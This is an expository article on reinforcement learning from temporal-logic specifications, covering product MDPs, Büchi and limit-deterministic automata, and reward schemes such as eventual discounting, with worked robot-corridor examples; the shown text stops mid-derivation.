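# Reinforcement learning from temporal-logic specifications: reward design, guarantees, and the verification of neural policies

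## What does it mean to learn a controller from a temporal-logic specification?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to control a system. After each action, the program observes what the system does next and receives a number, the reward, and over many trials it changes its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Someone has to write the rule that assigns rewards, and this is hard to do well. For a warehouse robot that must carry boxes to their places without hitting anything, the designer has to decide when to give the reward, how large the penalty for a collision should be relative to the reward for a delivery, and how much credit to give for partial progress. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, call this work tedious and error-prone, and suggest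 stating the task as a logical formula: eventually the robot is at the target, and always it is clear of obstacles.

Formulas of this kind belong to temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how something should behave over time. Amir Pnueli brought the best-known one, linear temporal logic (LTL), into computer science in 1977 as a way to reason about programs. Roboticists now use it too. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019) catalogues recurring robot tasks, such as patrolling a building at night, and gives formulas for them. When engineers know exactly how a system responds to every action, an algorithm can compute the best controller for a formula without any learning, which is called reactive synthesis. Engineers use learning when they don't know the responses in advance.

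### A robot in a corridor

The usual model of the controlled system is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions, an initial state s₀ and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For each state and action, these probabilities add up to 1. The Markov assumption is that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

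Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of four cells: from left to right, a stairwell X, a room A, a hall H and a room B. The robot starts in B. It has two actions, left and right, each of which moves it one cell in the chosen direction with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 the wheels slip and the robot stays where it is. There is a wall to the right of B, so "right" has no effect there. A robot that enters the stairwell falls and never gets out.

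A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it takes the finite run so far, s₀a₀s₁a₁…sₜ, and returns an action or a probability for each action. A policy that depends only on the current state is memoryless.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard assumptions about what a learning algorithm can use. The algorithm knows the states and actions but not the probabilities P. Instead, it has a simulator, which can be a program or the physical robot itself. Calling reset() puts the system back in its initial state, and calling step(a) carries out action a, draws the next state according to P and returns it. An algorithm that calls step(left) in the hall a few hundred times will find the robot in room A after roughly nine calls in ten, but the simulator never returns the probability 0.9 itself.

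### Adding up rewards

A reward function assigns a number to each transition, so an infinite run yields an infinite sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. To compare policies one needs a single number, and there are two common ways to get it. The discounted sum multiplies each later reward once more by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$J_\gamma(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

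With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and a reward that arrives 50 steps late keeps about half a percent of its value. The limit-average reward has no discounting. It is the long-run average per step:

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \liminf_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} r_i\Big].$$

Any finite opening stretch of the run drops out of this average, however good or bad it was.

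Q-learning is the classic algorithm for the discounted sum. It keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the discounted reward that follows if the robot takes a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm shifts the entry a little:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

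The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a newer one that includes the reward just observed, and the step size α sets how much of the gap to close. The resulting policy takes the action with the largest entry in each state. The algorithm never estimates P. If it keeps trying every action in every state and lowers α at a suitable rate, the table converges to the true values with probability 1. Variants exist for limit-average reward, but the convergence results that Alur and colleagues cite for them need extra assumptions about the MDP.

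### Three formulas and their probabilities

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite run. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, plain statements that hold or fail in each state, and a labelling function L lists which of them hold where. In the corridor, the propositions A and goal hold in room A, B holds in room B, obstacle holds in the stairwell, and the hall has no label. Formulas join propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or", and with four temporal operators:

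- X φ, "next φ": φ is true of the run that begins one step later.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ": ψ becomes true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.
- F φ, "eventually φ": φ is true now or at some later step. It is shorthand for "true U φ".
- G φ, "always φ": φ is true at every step from now on. It is shorthand for ¬F¬φ.

The definition, which Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020) write out in full in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, is recursive. The truth of a formula on a run depends on the truth of its parts on the later portions of that run, so operators can nest. For example, G F A means that at every step, A holds then or at some later step, which is equivalent to A holding infinitely often.

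Three formulas cover most of what one might want from the corridor robot. The reach formula is F goal. The safety formula is G ¬obstacle. The patrol formula is G F A ∧ G F B, "infinitely often A and infinitely often B". They differ in how much of a run it takes to settle them. A finite stretch can prove the reach formula true, and a finite stretch can prove the safety formula false. For patrol no finite stretch proves anything, because a robot that has made a thousand rounds may stop tomorrow and one that has idled for a year may start. Larger tasks are conjunctions of such pieces. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give an office robot that must patrol two offices, keep out of the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once, all in one line of LTL. (For deadlines and measured quantities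 there is a relative, signal temporal logic.)

Since the corridor is random, a policy does not simply satisfy a formula or fail it. It has a satisfaction probability, the probability that a run produced by the policy makes the formula true. Learning from a specification means finding a policy that maximises this probability when P is unknown. For the corridor:

| Policy | Reach | Safety | Patrol |
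|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left in B and H, right in A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Left until room A, then right until room B, and so on | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The probability of satisfying a specification can also lie strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the task is "go to room A, then return to room B", written F(A ∧ F B) in LTL, and a robot chooses its direction at every step by tossing a fair coin. The robot eventually reaches A. From there it has to reach the cell two to the right before the cell one to the left, which a fair random walk does with probability 1/3.

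Satisfaction probability and reward can rank the same two policies in opposite order. Jothimurugan and colleagues show this with a four-state system. From the start, a quick route leads immediately to the target or to a dead end, with probability 1/2 each. A slow route leads to a waiting state, from which the system moves to the target with a small probability ε at each step. Both the target and the dead end are permanent. The slow route reaches the target with probability 1 and the quick one with probability 1/2, so the slow route is better under the formula "eventually target". Suppose the reward is 1 for each step spent in the target. The discounted sum is then γ/(2(1−γ)) for the quick route and εγ²/((1−γ)(1−γ+γε)) for the slow one. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, these are 4.5 and 0.74, so the discounted reward is higher for the route that fails half the time. The limit average reward ranks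 the routes in the same order as the formula here, with 1/2 for the quick route and 1 for the slow one.

### Why the present state is not enough

Besides discounting, another source of trouble is a reward function that depends only on states and actions. In the errand from B to A and back, the robot crosses the hall twice. Moving left is correct on the way out and should be rewarded, but it is a mistake on the way home. Such a function must give the same reward both times.

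Different reward values would not remove this difficulty. By a basic theorem about finite MDPs, every such reward function and discount factor has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. In the hall, such a policy must either always turn left, so the robot never gets back to B, or always turn right, so it never gets to A. At least one optimal policy is therefore certain to fail the errand. Randomness does not solve the problem. A robot that tosses a coin in the hall and always turns right in room A does complete the errand eventually, but any reward function that made this policy optimal would have to value left and right equally in the hall, which would make both failing policies optimal too.

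Switching to the limit average does not help either. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves this with a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. In the start state the car can stay put or drive to the station, and from the station it comes back. If the car visits once and then stays put for ever, its long-run average equals the reward for staying put. A car that never visits has the same average, so no reward on single transitions can distinguish the two.

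In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three notions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies and an ordering of trajectories. For each, they proved that there is a task in some environment that no ordinary reward function can express. One of their examples has two states with two actions each, and the designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally optimal also makes the fourth optimal. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward function or report that none exists. These results assume a fixed set of states, however, and the standard remedy is to enlarge it.

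### An automaton supplies the memory

What the robot lacks in the hall is one piece of information, namely which room comes next. A finite automaton can hold it. An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels of a run one by one and changes state according to fixed rules. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite run if it passes through certain accepting states infinitely often. Manganaris and colleagues draw one with three states for a patrol of two offices, and the corridor needs one of the same shape:

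- In state q₀, "round complete", it goes to q₂ if the label A appears and to q₁ otherwise.
- In state q₁, "A is due", it goes to q₂ when the label A appears and otherwise stays.
- In state q₂, "B is due", it goes to q₀ when the label B appears and otherwise stays.

The automaton starts in q₀, its only accepting state. Each return to q₀ means the robot has visited A and then B. If the robot visits both rooms infinitely often, the automaton returns to q₀ infinitely often. If the robot visits either room only finitely often, the automaton eventually gets stuck in q₁ or q₂. The automaton therefore accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the patrol formula.

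The next step is to run the robot and the automaton side by side in a product MDP. Its states are all pairs (s, q) of a cell and an automaton state, here 4 × 3 = 12, and its actions are the robot's. When the robot moves from s to s′, the automaton reads the label of s′ and moves from q to the state q′ given by its rules. The pair therefore moves from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the original probability P(s, a, s′), and every other transition has probability 0.

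Suppose the robot starts at (B, q₀) and chooses left. With probability 0.9 it enters the hall, which has no label, so the automaton moves to q₁ and the pair becomes (H, q₁). With probability 0.1 the wheels slip and the robot stays in B, so the automaton reads B and the pair becomes (B, q₁). From (H, q₁), left leads to room A, the automaton reads A, and the pair becomes (A, q₂). Right then leads back into the hall, where the robot was two moves ago, but the pair is now (H, q₂). Six of the twelve pairs are reachable. The table gives an action for each of them, and following these actions achieves the patrol.

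| Pair | Status of the round | Action | Next pair (0.9) | After a slip (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (B, q₀) | just completed | left | (H, q₁) | (B, q₁) |
| (B, q₁) | A is due | left | (H, q₁) | (B, q₁) |
| (H, q₁) | A is due | left | (A, q₂) | (H, q₁) |
| (A, q₂) | B is due | right | (H, q₂) | (A, q₂) |
| (H, q₂) | B is due | right | (B, q₀) | (H, q₂) |
| (X, q₂) | lost | any | (X, q₂) | (X, q₂) |

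The hall now appears as two states with two different actions, and the rule that chooses between them is memoryless on pairs. As a policy for the robot alone, the same rule needs memory, but its satisfaction probability is the same. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) states this correspondence for products in general. On a product of this type, it is enough to consider deterministic memoryless policies, and *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) also relies on this fact.

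In the product, the robot satisfies the patrol formula if and only if it enters the pair (B, q₀) infinitely often. A reward of 1 for each entry depends only on the current transition of the product, so Q-learning can use it. Under the policy in the table, a round takes four successful moves, each of which needs 10/9 steps on average, so the limit-average reward is 9/40, or 0.225. A robot that tosses a coin whenever it is in the hall, and otherwise follows the table, needs eight successful moves per round on average and earns half as much. Both policies satisfy the formula with probability 1, but the reward measures how fast the robot completes its rounds, which the formula does not specify.

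According to Alur and colleagues, most papers in the field translate the formula into an automaton, form the product, attach rewards to its transitions, and run an off-the-shelf learning algorithm. (In a reward machine, the automaton emits the rewards itself.) This works even though the probabilities are unknown, because nobody has to write the product down. As in most implementations, the program in *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the current automaton state in a variable and updates it from the labels it observes after each step.

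The three-state automaton imposes an order, A before B, that the formula does not contain, so a robot that passes through B while A is due gets no credit for it. Oura and colleagues avoid this with an automaton that has one set of accepting transitions per room and accepts a run if transitions from both sets occur infinitely often. They add a binary vector that records which rooms the robot has visited since the last complete round, in any order, so that rewards can arrive more often.

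The other complication is that some formulas, such as the standard example F G B ("eventually always B"), have no deterministic Büchi automaton. Such an automaton would have to recognise when the robot has entered B for good, but this depends on the robot's future moves. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) can instead jump, without reading a label, into a part where every further move is deterministic. For F G B, the jump is a guess that the robot will stay in B from then on, and the automaton does not accept if the guess is wrong. Every LTL formula has an LDBA. In the product, the jump becomes an extra action that changes the automaton's state while the robot stands still, so the policy learns when to take it.

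### What the formula replaces, and what it leaves open

A hand-written reward both states the task and guides the learner towards accomplishing it. Abel and colleagues, following earlier work, call the guidance "bread crumbs". These two functions can conflict. Suppose the designer of the warehouse robot adds a penalty proportional to the distance from the target, so that the robot gets some feedback before its first delivery. The robot learns faster, but a long safe detour now incurs a larger penalty than a short path past an obstacle, so the designer may have unintentionally changed the task.

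A formula specifies the task but doesn't guide the learner toward completing it. In the corridor example, the learner is rewarded only for entering (B, q₀). With four cells, it soon does so by chance, but a robot arm that has to pick up a cube may never earn its reward that way. Cloete and colleagues report that unguided exploration makes such subgoals infeasible to learn, so they add to the reward a measure of closeness to the next subgoal, in a form that leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

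Getting from the formula to a working controller raises three questions, which papers in this area do not always separate. The first is whether the reward is faithful to the formula. This depends on how the two criteria rank policies, not on learning. In the system with the quick and the slow route, an algorithm with unlimited data and a discount factor of 0.9 would settle on the quick route, which is the wrong one, and more training would only reinforce that choice.

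Even if the reward is faithful to the specification, the learning algorithm may not find the best policy. Q-learning's convergence guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many steps, so it doesn't bound how many steps are needed to reach a good policy. It also assumes a table with one entry per state and action. When the state is a camera image or a vector of joint angles, a neural network replaces the table and the guarantee no longer applies.

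A formula has a clear advantage over a reward when someone wants to check the finished policy because, as Alur and colleagues point out, one can test the policy against the formula independently of how the training went. For the corridor, with P known, the check is a small calculation on six pairs. But for a physical robot with a neural policy, there is no list of states to go through, P is unknown, and the runs that the patrol formula describes never end.

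## How is a formula about infinite behaviour turned into a reward?

In the corridor, a reward of 1 for each entry into (B, q₀) steers Q-learning towards a patrolling policy. The same method can lead to a bad policy in other systems, and researchers have proposed a series of replacements since 2014, most of which fix a fault in an earlier one. They all still translate the formula into an automaton, combine it with the system to form a product MDP, and run an ordinary learning algorithm on the result. They differ in the kind of automaton they use and in how they assign rewards, and sometimes special discount factors, to the accepting states or transitions of the product.

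### Reward machines

The simplest way to combine an automaton with rewards is to let the automaton emit them. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, define a simple reward machine over a set of propositions Π as a tuple (U, δᵤ, δᵣ, u₀, γ), where U is a finite set of machine states and u₀ is the initial one. If wₖ is the set of propositions that hold at step k, the machine moves from state uₖ to uₖ₊₁ = δᵤ(uₖ, wₖ) and emits the reward δᵣ(uₖ, uₖ₊₁). The score of a run is the sum of γᵏ δᵣ(uₖ, uₖ₊₁) over all steps, where γ is the discount factor.

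Three machine states are enough for the task "go to room A, then return to room B": "A is due", "B is due" and "done". Label A moves the machine from the first state to the second, label B moves it from the second to the third, and otherwise its state doesn't change. The move into "done" gives a reward of 1, and all other moves give 0. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) uses a more general definition, in which each machine state returns a reward function over the system's state, action and next state, so the designer can also penalize energy use while B is due.

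Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) proposed the device in *Reward Machines* because learning algorithms usually treat the reward function as a black box, even though someone had to program it and could show the learner the code. A learner with access to the machine can use each observed step more than once. For example, a move from the hall into room A is progress if A is the next room to visit and a detour if B is, and the learner can update the table entries for both cases from that one observation.

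A reward machine has the expressive power of a finite automaton that reads finite sequences, so it can express only regular languages. It can reward a completed errand. It can also reward every completed patrol round, as the corridor automaton does, but the objective is then a discounted sum that depends partly on how quickly the rounds follow one another, and "infinitely often" is no longer part of it. For this reason Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, describe reward machines as strictly less expressive than LTL. Formulas about infinite behaviour need an automaton with an acceptance condition and a reward that respects that condition.

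### Rewards from Rabin automata, and a counterexample

The first attempt used deterministic Rabin automata, which can express every LTL formula. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of state sets (Goodᵢ, Badᵢ), and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits Goodᵢ infinitely often and Badᵢ only finitely often. For F G B, one pair is enough, with the automaton state for "in B" in the good set and the state for "elsewhere" in the bad set.

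Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, turned each pair into a reward function on the product. States in Goodᵢ earn a positive reward, states in Badᵢ a negative one, and all other states zero. The learner runs once for each pair and maximises the discounted sum of rewards. The designer then checks which of the resulting policies satisfies the formula with probability 1, which is a simple graph computation once the transition probabilities are known or estimated. They proved that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for at least one pair every reward-optimal policy does too, provided the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1. The theorem does not cover formulas that no policy can satisfy with probability 1, for which they offered only case studies, including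 the control of a small traffic network.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) refuted the theorem in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of a robot on four cells arranged in a square. The robot starts in one corner. The two neighbouring corners are labelled g₀ and g₁, and the opposite corner is labelled b, for "bad". The action "rest" leaves the robot where it is. The action "go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The formula is (F G g₀ ∨ F G g₁) ∧ G ¬b, so the robot must eventually stay in either the g₀ corner or the g₁ corner forever, and never enter the b corner. The robot can satisfy the formula with probability 1 by choosing "go" once and "rest" from then on.

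The Rabin automaton for this formula has two pairs, one for settling in g₀ and one for settling in g₁, and the learner can maximise the reward for only one pair at a time. Under the reward for g₀, a robot that lands in g₁ gains nothing by resting there, so it does better to go again. This takes it back to the start with probability 1 − p and into the bad corner with probability p. The probability x that this robot eventually settles in g₀ satisfies x = p + (1 − p)²x, so x = 1/(2 − p). The same calculation for the other pair gives 1/(1 + p). With p = 1/2, both reward functions lead to a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 2/3, because each reward function fixes the target corner before chance determines where the robot lands. Another policy satisfies the formula with probability 1.

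### Free choices become actions

A Büchi automaton avoids this problem because it has one accepting set and no bad sets. But some LTL formulas, such as F G B, have no deterministic Büchi automaton. Fully nondeterministic Büchi automata, in which the same label may lead to several next states, can express every LTL formula, but their choices may depend on the future, which a controller in a random system does not know. As *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) recounts, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis built on work by Vardi to introduce limit-deterministic Büchi automata (LDBAs) as a model between the two, in order to decide whether a random system satisfies a formula with probability 1.

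*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) defines an LDBA as an automaton whose states fall into an initial part and an accepting part. The accepting part contains all the accepting states, and no transition leaves it. From every state, each label leads to exactly one next state. Some states in the initial part, but none in the accepting part, also have ε-moves, which read no label. These moves are the only free choices.

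In the product MDP, an ε-move to automaton state q′ is an extra action, ε_q′. It leads from (s, q) to (s, q′) with probability 1, and the robot's own actions keep their usual probabilities. The timing of the jump can matter a lot. For F G B, any label other than B after the jump sends the automaton permanently to a dead state. Suppose the corridor robot is in the hall and plans to go right for ever. If it jumps now, its next move must still succeed, so the run is accepting with probability 0.9. If it waits to jump until it is in room B, the probability is 1. The learner cannot undo a premature jump within a run, but it can jump at a better time in the next run.

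LDBAs can also be smaller than deterministic Rabin automata. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, point out that the size of a deterministic Rabin automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. An LDBA needs only exponential size for formulas with no "until" inside an "always". For other formulas, the two kinds of automaton are about the same size.

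### When an automaton is good for MDPs

The early jump in the hall shows that the automaton can reject a run that satisfies the formula because of bad choices along the way. With an LDBA of the right kind this does no harm, because another policy makes the same moves and jumps at a better time. With other automata, there may be no such policy. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives a small Büchi automaton that accepts every infinite sequence of the letters a and b. Before each letter, the automaton has to choose a state that fits either a or b, and a wrong choice ends the run. When a fair coin produces the letters, every sequence is in the automaton's language, so the probability of satisfying the objective is 1. But any strategy will eventually guess wrong with probability 1, so the probability of an accepting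 run in the product is 0. A learner that maximises this second probability cannot tell one strategy from another, because they all score 0.

For a system M and an automaton 𝒜, let PSem be the highest probability, over all policies, that the run's labels form a sequence in the language of 𝒜. Let PSyn be the highest probability of an accepting run in the product, where the policy also makes the automaton's choices. PSyn never exceeds PSem, and an automaton is good for MDPs if the two are equal for every finite MDP. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) describes the same idea as a game between a player, who chooses the system's actions and resolves the automaton's free choices, and nature, which draws the next state. The automaton is good for MDPs if having to resolve its choices never lowers the player's highest probability of winning.

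Deterministic automata are trivially good for MDPs, and so are LDBAs that meet some side conditions. The conditions matter because, as Hasanbeig and colleagues warn, some of the LDBAs that programs generate from formulas are unsuitable for computing probabilities.

An automaton can pass this test and still be hard to learn with. The usual construction of an LDBA starts from a nondeterministic automaton and makes its one jump by guessing a set of that automaton's states, so there may be exponentially many possible jumps. If the system is known, an algorithm can easily find the right jump by working backwards from the accepting part. A learner works forwards and has to try the jumps, most of which are mistakes that it cannot correct within the run. Hahn and colleagues therefore constructed "slim" automata, which have at most two possible next states at each step and remain good for MDPs, although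 most of them are not limit-deterministic. In their experiments, learning went better when the automaton allowed fewer wrong choices and let the learner recover from them.

### The same reward for every accepting visit

With a suitable automaton in hand, the formula has become a simpler requirement: visit the accepting pairs of the product infinitely often. Every scheme that follows scores a run z₀, z₁, z₂, … of the product by an expression of the same form,

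$$G=\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} R(z_i)\prod_{j=0}^{i-1}\Gamma(z_j),$$

in which R(z) is the reward at the pair z and Γ(z) is the discount factor that applies when the run leaves z. The fixed-reward scheme sets R to 1 at accepting pairs and 0 elsewhere, with the same Γ = γ everywhere.

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give an example in which the discounted score favours the action less likely to satisfy the formula. The robot chooses once between two actions. Action a leads to an accepting pair that recurs every second step for ever. Action b leads, with probability α, to an accepting pair that recurs at every step, and with probability 1 − α to a dead end. The satisfaction probability is 1 for a and α for b. The discounted score is 1/(1 − γ²) for a and α/(1 − γ) for b, so b scores higher whenever α is greater than 1/(1 + γ).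 For γ = 0.99 and α = 0.8, the scores are about 50 and 80, so the learner chooses b, which fails one time in five but otherwise collects rewards twice as often. Raising γ solved the problem in the example with the quick and the slow route, but here it lowers the threshold towards 1/2, so b scores higher for more values of α.

The limit-average reward still gives a partial guarantee. In a finite product, a memoryless policy has a positive long-run average only if its runs have a positive probability of visiting accepting pairs infinitely often. So if any policy can satisfy the formula with positive probability, the policy with the best average does too, though its probability may be far below the maximum.

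Researchers disagree about some related schemes. Hasanbeig and colleagues attached rewards to the accepting sets of an LDBA and present a proof that, in finite systems, maximising these rewards is asymptotically equivalent to maximising the satisfaction probability. Bozkurt and colleagues object that the algorithm may miss a policy that satisfies the formula with certainty when the system has regions where the robot can circulate without acceptance. Experiments by Shao and Kwiatkowska support the objection, since a version of the method failed to converge to the best policy on a small grid built around such a region. Readers can compare the rules in the tool *Mungojerrie*. Its description, *Mungojerrie* (2021), lists the reward schemes in version 1.0 and warns that one of them may produce sub-optimal strategies.

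### Ending the run at random

The fixed reward measures how often accepting visits occur, but the formula requires only that they never stop. Hahn and colleagues remove this dependence on frequency by adding a success state to the product. Each time the run makes an accepting transition, it moves to the success state with probability 1 − λ and carries on as before with probability λ, where the designer picks λ between 0 and 1. The learner then maximises the probability of reaching the success state.

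A run that makes accepting visits for ever gets infinitely many chances to end in success, so it does so with probability 1, however far apart the visits are. A run that makes k accepting visits and then no more ends in success with probability 1 − λᵏ, which is at most k(1 − λ). Let a(π) be the satisfaction probability of a policy π, let p(π) be its score in the modified system, and let f(π) be the expected number of accepting visits before the run settles into the set of pairs where it will stay. Then

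$$a(\pi)\;\le\;p(\pi)\;\le\;a(\pi)+(1-\lambda)\,f(\pi).$$

The score is never below the true satisfaction probability and exceeds it by at most (1 − λ) f(π). Let δ be the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best, and let f_max be the largest value of f over all deterministic memoryless policies. Hahn and colleagues prove that if (1 − λ) f_max is smaller than δ, every policy with the highest score also has the highest satisfaction probability. The proof needs a finite system and an LDBA that is good for MDPs. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any λ between 0 and 1 works, because only policies that satisfy the formula with probability 1 have a score of exactly 1.

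Even in that favourable case the learner may need a λ close to 1. In a test system with 41 states, one choice leads through a long series of accepting transitions into a region without any, and the other leads, with no reward on the way, to a region that is accepting for ever. In theory the second choice has the higher score for every λ, but Q-learning, with 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, could not tell the two choices apart when λ was small. The resulting mixed policy satisfied the objective with probability 0.5. That probability jumped to 1 as λ approached 1, but the estimate for the first choice reached its true value of 0 only at λ = 0.9999.

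### How close to 1 is close enough?

Suppose the learner must choose between two imperfect policies. Policy A satisfies the formula with probability 0.5, and its failing runs make no accepting visits. Policy B makes exactly 10 accepting visits in every run, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0. In the sink scheme, A scores 0.5 for every λ and B scores 1 − λ¹⁰.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Preferred policy |
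|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.65 | B |
| 0.933 | 0.5 | 0.50 | about equal |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.40 | A |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.10 | A |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.01 | A |

With λ = 0.9, the learner chooses a policy that is certain to fail. Its choice changes at λ ≈ 0.933, where λ¹⁰ = 0.5. The general condition is slightly stricter, since with f_max = 10 and δ = 0.5 it requires 1 − λ < 0.05, or λ > 0.95.

Both numbers in the condition follow from the system's transition probabilities, which the learner does not know at the start. If B made 1,000 accepting visits before failing, the switch would come at λ ≈ 0.9993. If B still made 10 visits but A succeeded with probability 0.01, the switch would come at λ ≈ 0.999.

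The corridor shows how small the decisive probability can be. Suppose the floor in room A is wet, and in each round of the patrol the robot slides into the stairwell with probability ε. A robot that patrols regardless will fall with probability 1, after 1/ε rounds on average. Its score in the sink scheme is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\lambda)}{1-\lambda(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For ε = 0.001 and λ = 0.99 this is about 0.91, compared with 0.5 for an alternative that patrols safely for ever with probability 0.5. The safe alternative scores higher only if λ is above about 0.999, or about 1 − ε in general. For any λ fixed in advance, the reward therefore favours the wrong choice in a corridor with a small enough ε, in keeping with the theorem that no discounted reward works for all systems. Watching the robot first only partly solves this, because with ε = 0.001 a robot completes 500 rounds without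 a fall about 60 percent of the time, and until it falls its record looks the same as that of a robot on a dry floor.

### Discounting only when a reward arrives

A λ close to 1 delays the reward. With λ = 0.99, a successful run needs 100 accepting visits on average before it reaches the success state, and the learner receives nothing until then. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) proposes a reward of 1 at every accepting transition, whether or not the run then ends. Each such transition ends the run with probability 1 − λ, so the expected number of accepting transitions, multiplied by 1 − λ, equals the probability of reaching the success state. The two objectives therefore rank all policies identically, but the new rewards start with the first accepting visit.

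The success state is then unnecessary. A run is still going after i accepting transitions with probability λⁱ, so the learner can leave the system unchanged and assign a reward of λⁱ to an accepting transition preceded by i others. In terms of R and Γ, accepting pairs have reward 1 and discount factor λ, and all other pairs have reward 0 and discount factor 1. In the note's words, the rule is "discount whenever you have earned a reward".

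Voloshin and colleagues arrived at the same objective and named it eventual discounting. Policy B, with its 10 visits, collects 1 + λ + … + λ⁹, and multiplying by 1 − λ gives 1 − λ¹⁰ again. The numbers in the table therefore carry over, and so does the question of how to choose λ. In place of a threshold, their theorem bounds the loss for every value of λ. If π_λ is the policy that is best under eventual discounting, then

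$$\sup_{\pi}\Pr[\pi\models\varphi]-\Pr[\pi_\lambda\models\varphi]\;\le\;2\ln\frac{1}{\lambda}\;\sup_{\pi}O_\pi,$$

where Oπ is the expected number of accepting visits in those runs of π that violate the formula. In the example the largest Oπ is 10. For λ = 0.99 the loss is at most 0.2, and for λ = 0.999 at most 0.02. For λ = 0.9 the bound is 2.1, which says nothing about a difference of two probabilities.

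A finite system has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so the largest Oπ is finite and the loss goes to 0 as λ approaches 1. With continuous states or actions, the largest Oπ can be infinite. Suppose the corridor robot can choose its speed, and its chance of falling in each round shrinks as it drives more slowly but never reaches 0. Each of these policies eventually fails, but by driving slowly enough the robot can complete any number of rounds first, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for any λ. Voloshin and colleagues say that nobody could tell such policies from optimal ones "until the heat death of the universe", and suspect that the difficulty is unavoidable without strong assumptions about the system. An engineer might accept a robot that fails after a billion rounds, but it would still violate the formula.

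### Two discount factors

Eventual discounting uses a discount factor of 1 between accepting visits, which can leave Q-learning with wrong values. Suppose the robot can circulate in a region without ever making an accepting visit. The reward there is 0 and the discount factor is 1, so the learning rule only requires the value of each pair to equal the best value among its successors. The correct value is 0, but any other constant also satisfies the rule. If every table entry starts at 1, Q-learning's updates do not lower the entries in this region, and the robot may circulate there for ever. Bozkurt and colleagues raise this objection against the sink scheme, which has the same undiscounted steps.

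Their own scheme, from 2019, puts a discount on every step but makes it much weaker between accepting visits. It has two discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂, both below 1:

$$R(z)=\begin{cases}1-\gamma_1 & z \text{ accepting}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \Gamma(z)=\begin{cases}\gamma_1 & z \text{ accepting}\\ \gamma_2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The learning algorithm is ordinary Q-learning, with Γ(z) in place of the fixed discount factor.

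The guarantee requires that γ₂ approach 1 much faster than γ₁, so that (1 − γ₂)/(1 − γ₁) tends to 0 as both approach 1. Under this condition, the value of every memoryless policy tends to its satisfaction probability. Since a finite system has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, there is a threshold beyond which every reward-optimal policy maximises the satisfaction probability. As with the sink scheme, the proof shows that the threshold exists, but its value depends on the unknown system.

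The condition on the ratio keeps the time between visits from counting. If a run returns to an accepting pair for ever, with n other steps in between on average, the value of that pair is at least

$$\frac{1}{1+n\,\frac{1-\gamma_2}{1-\gamma_1}-n(1-\gamma_2)}.$$

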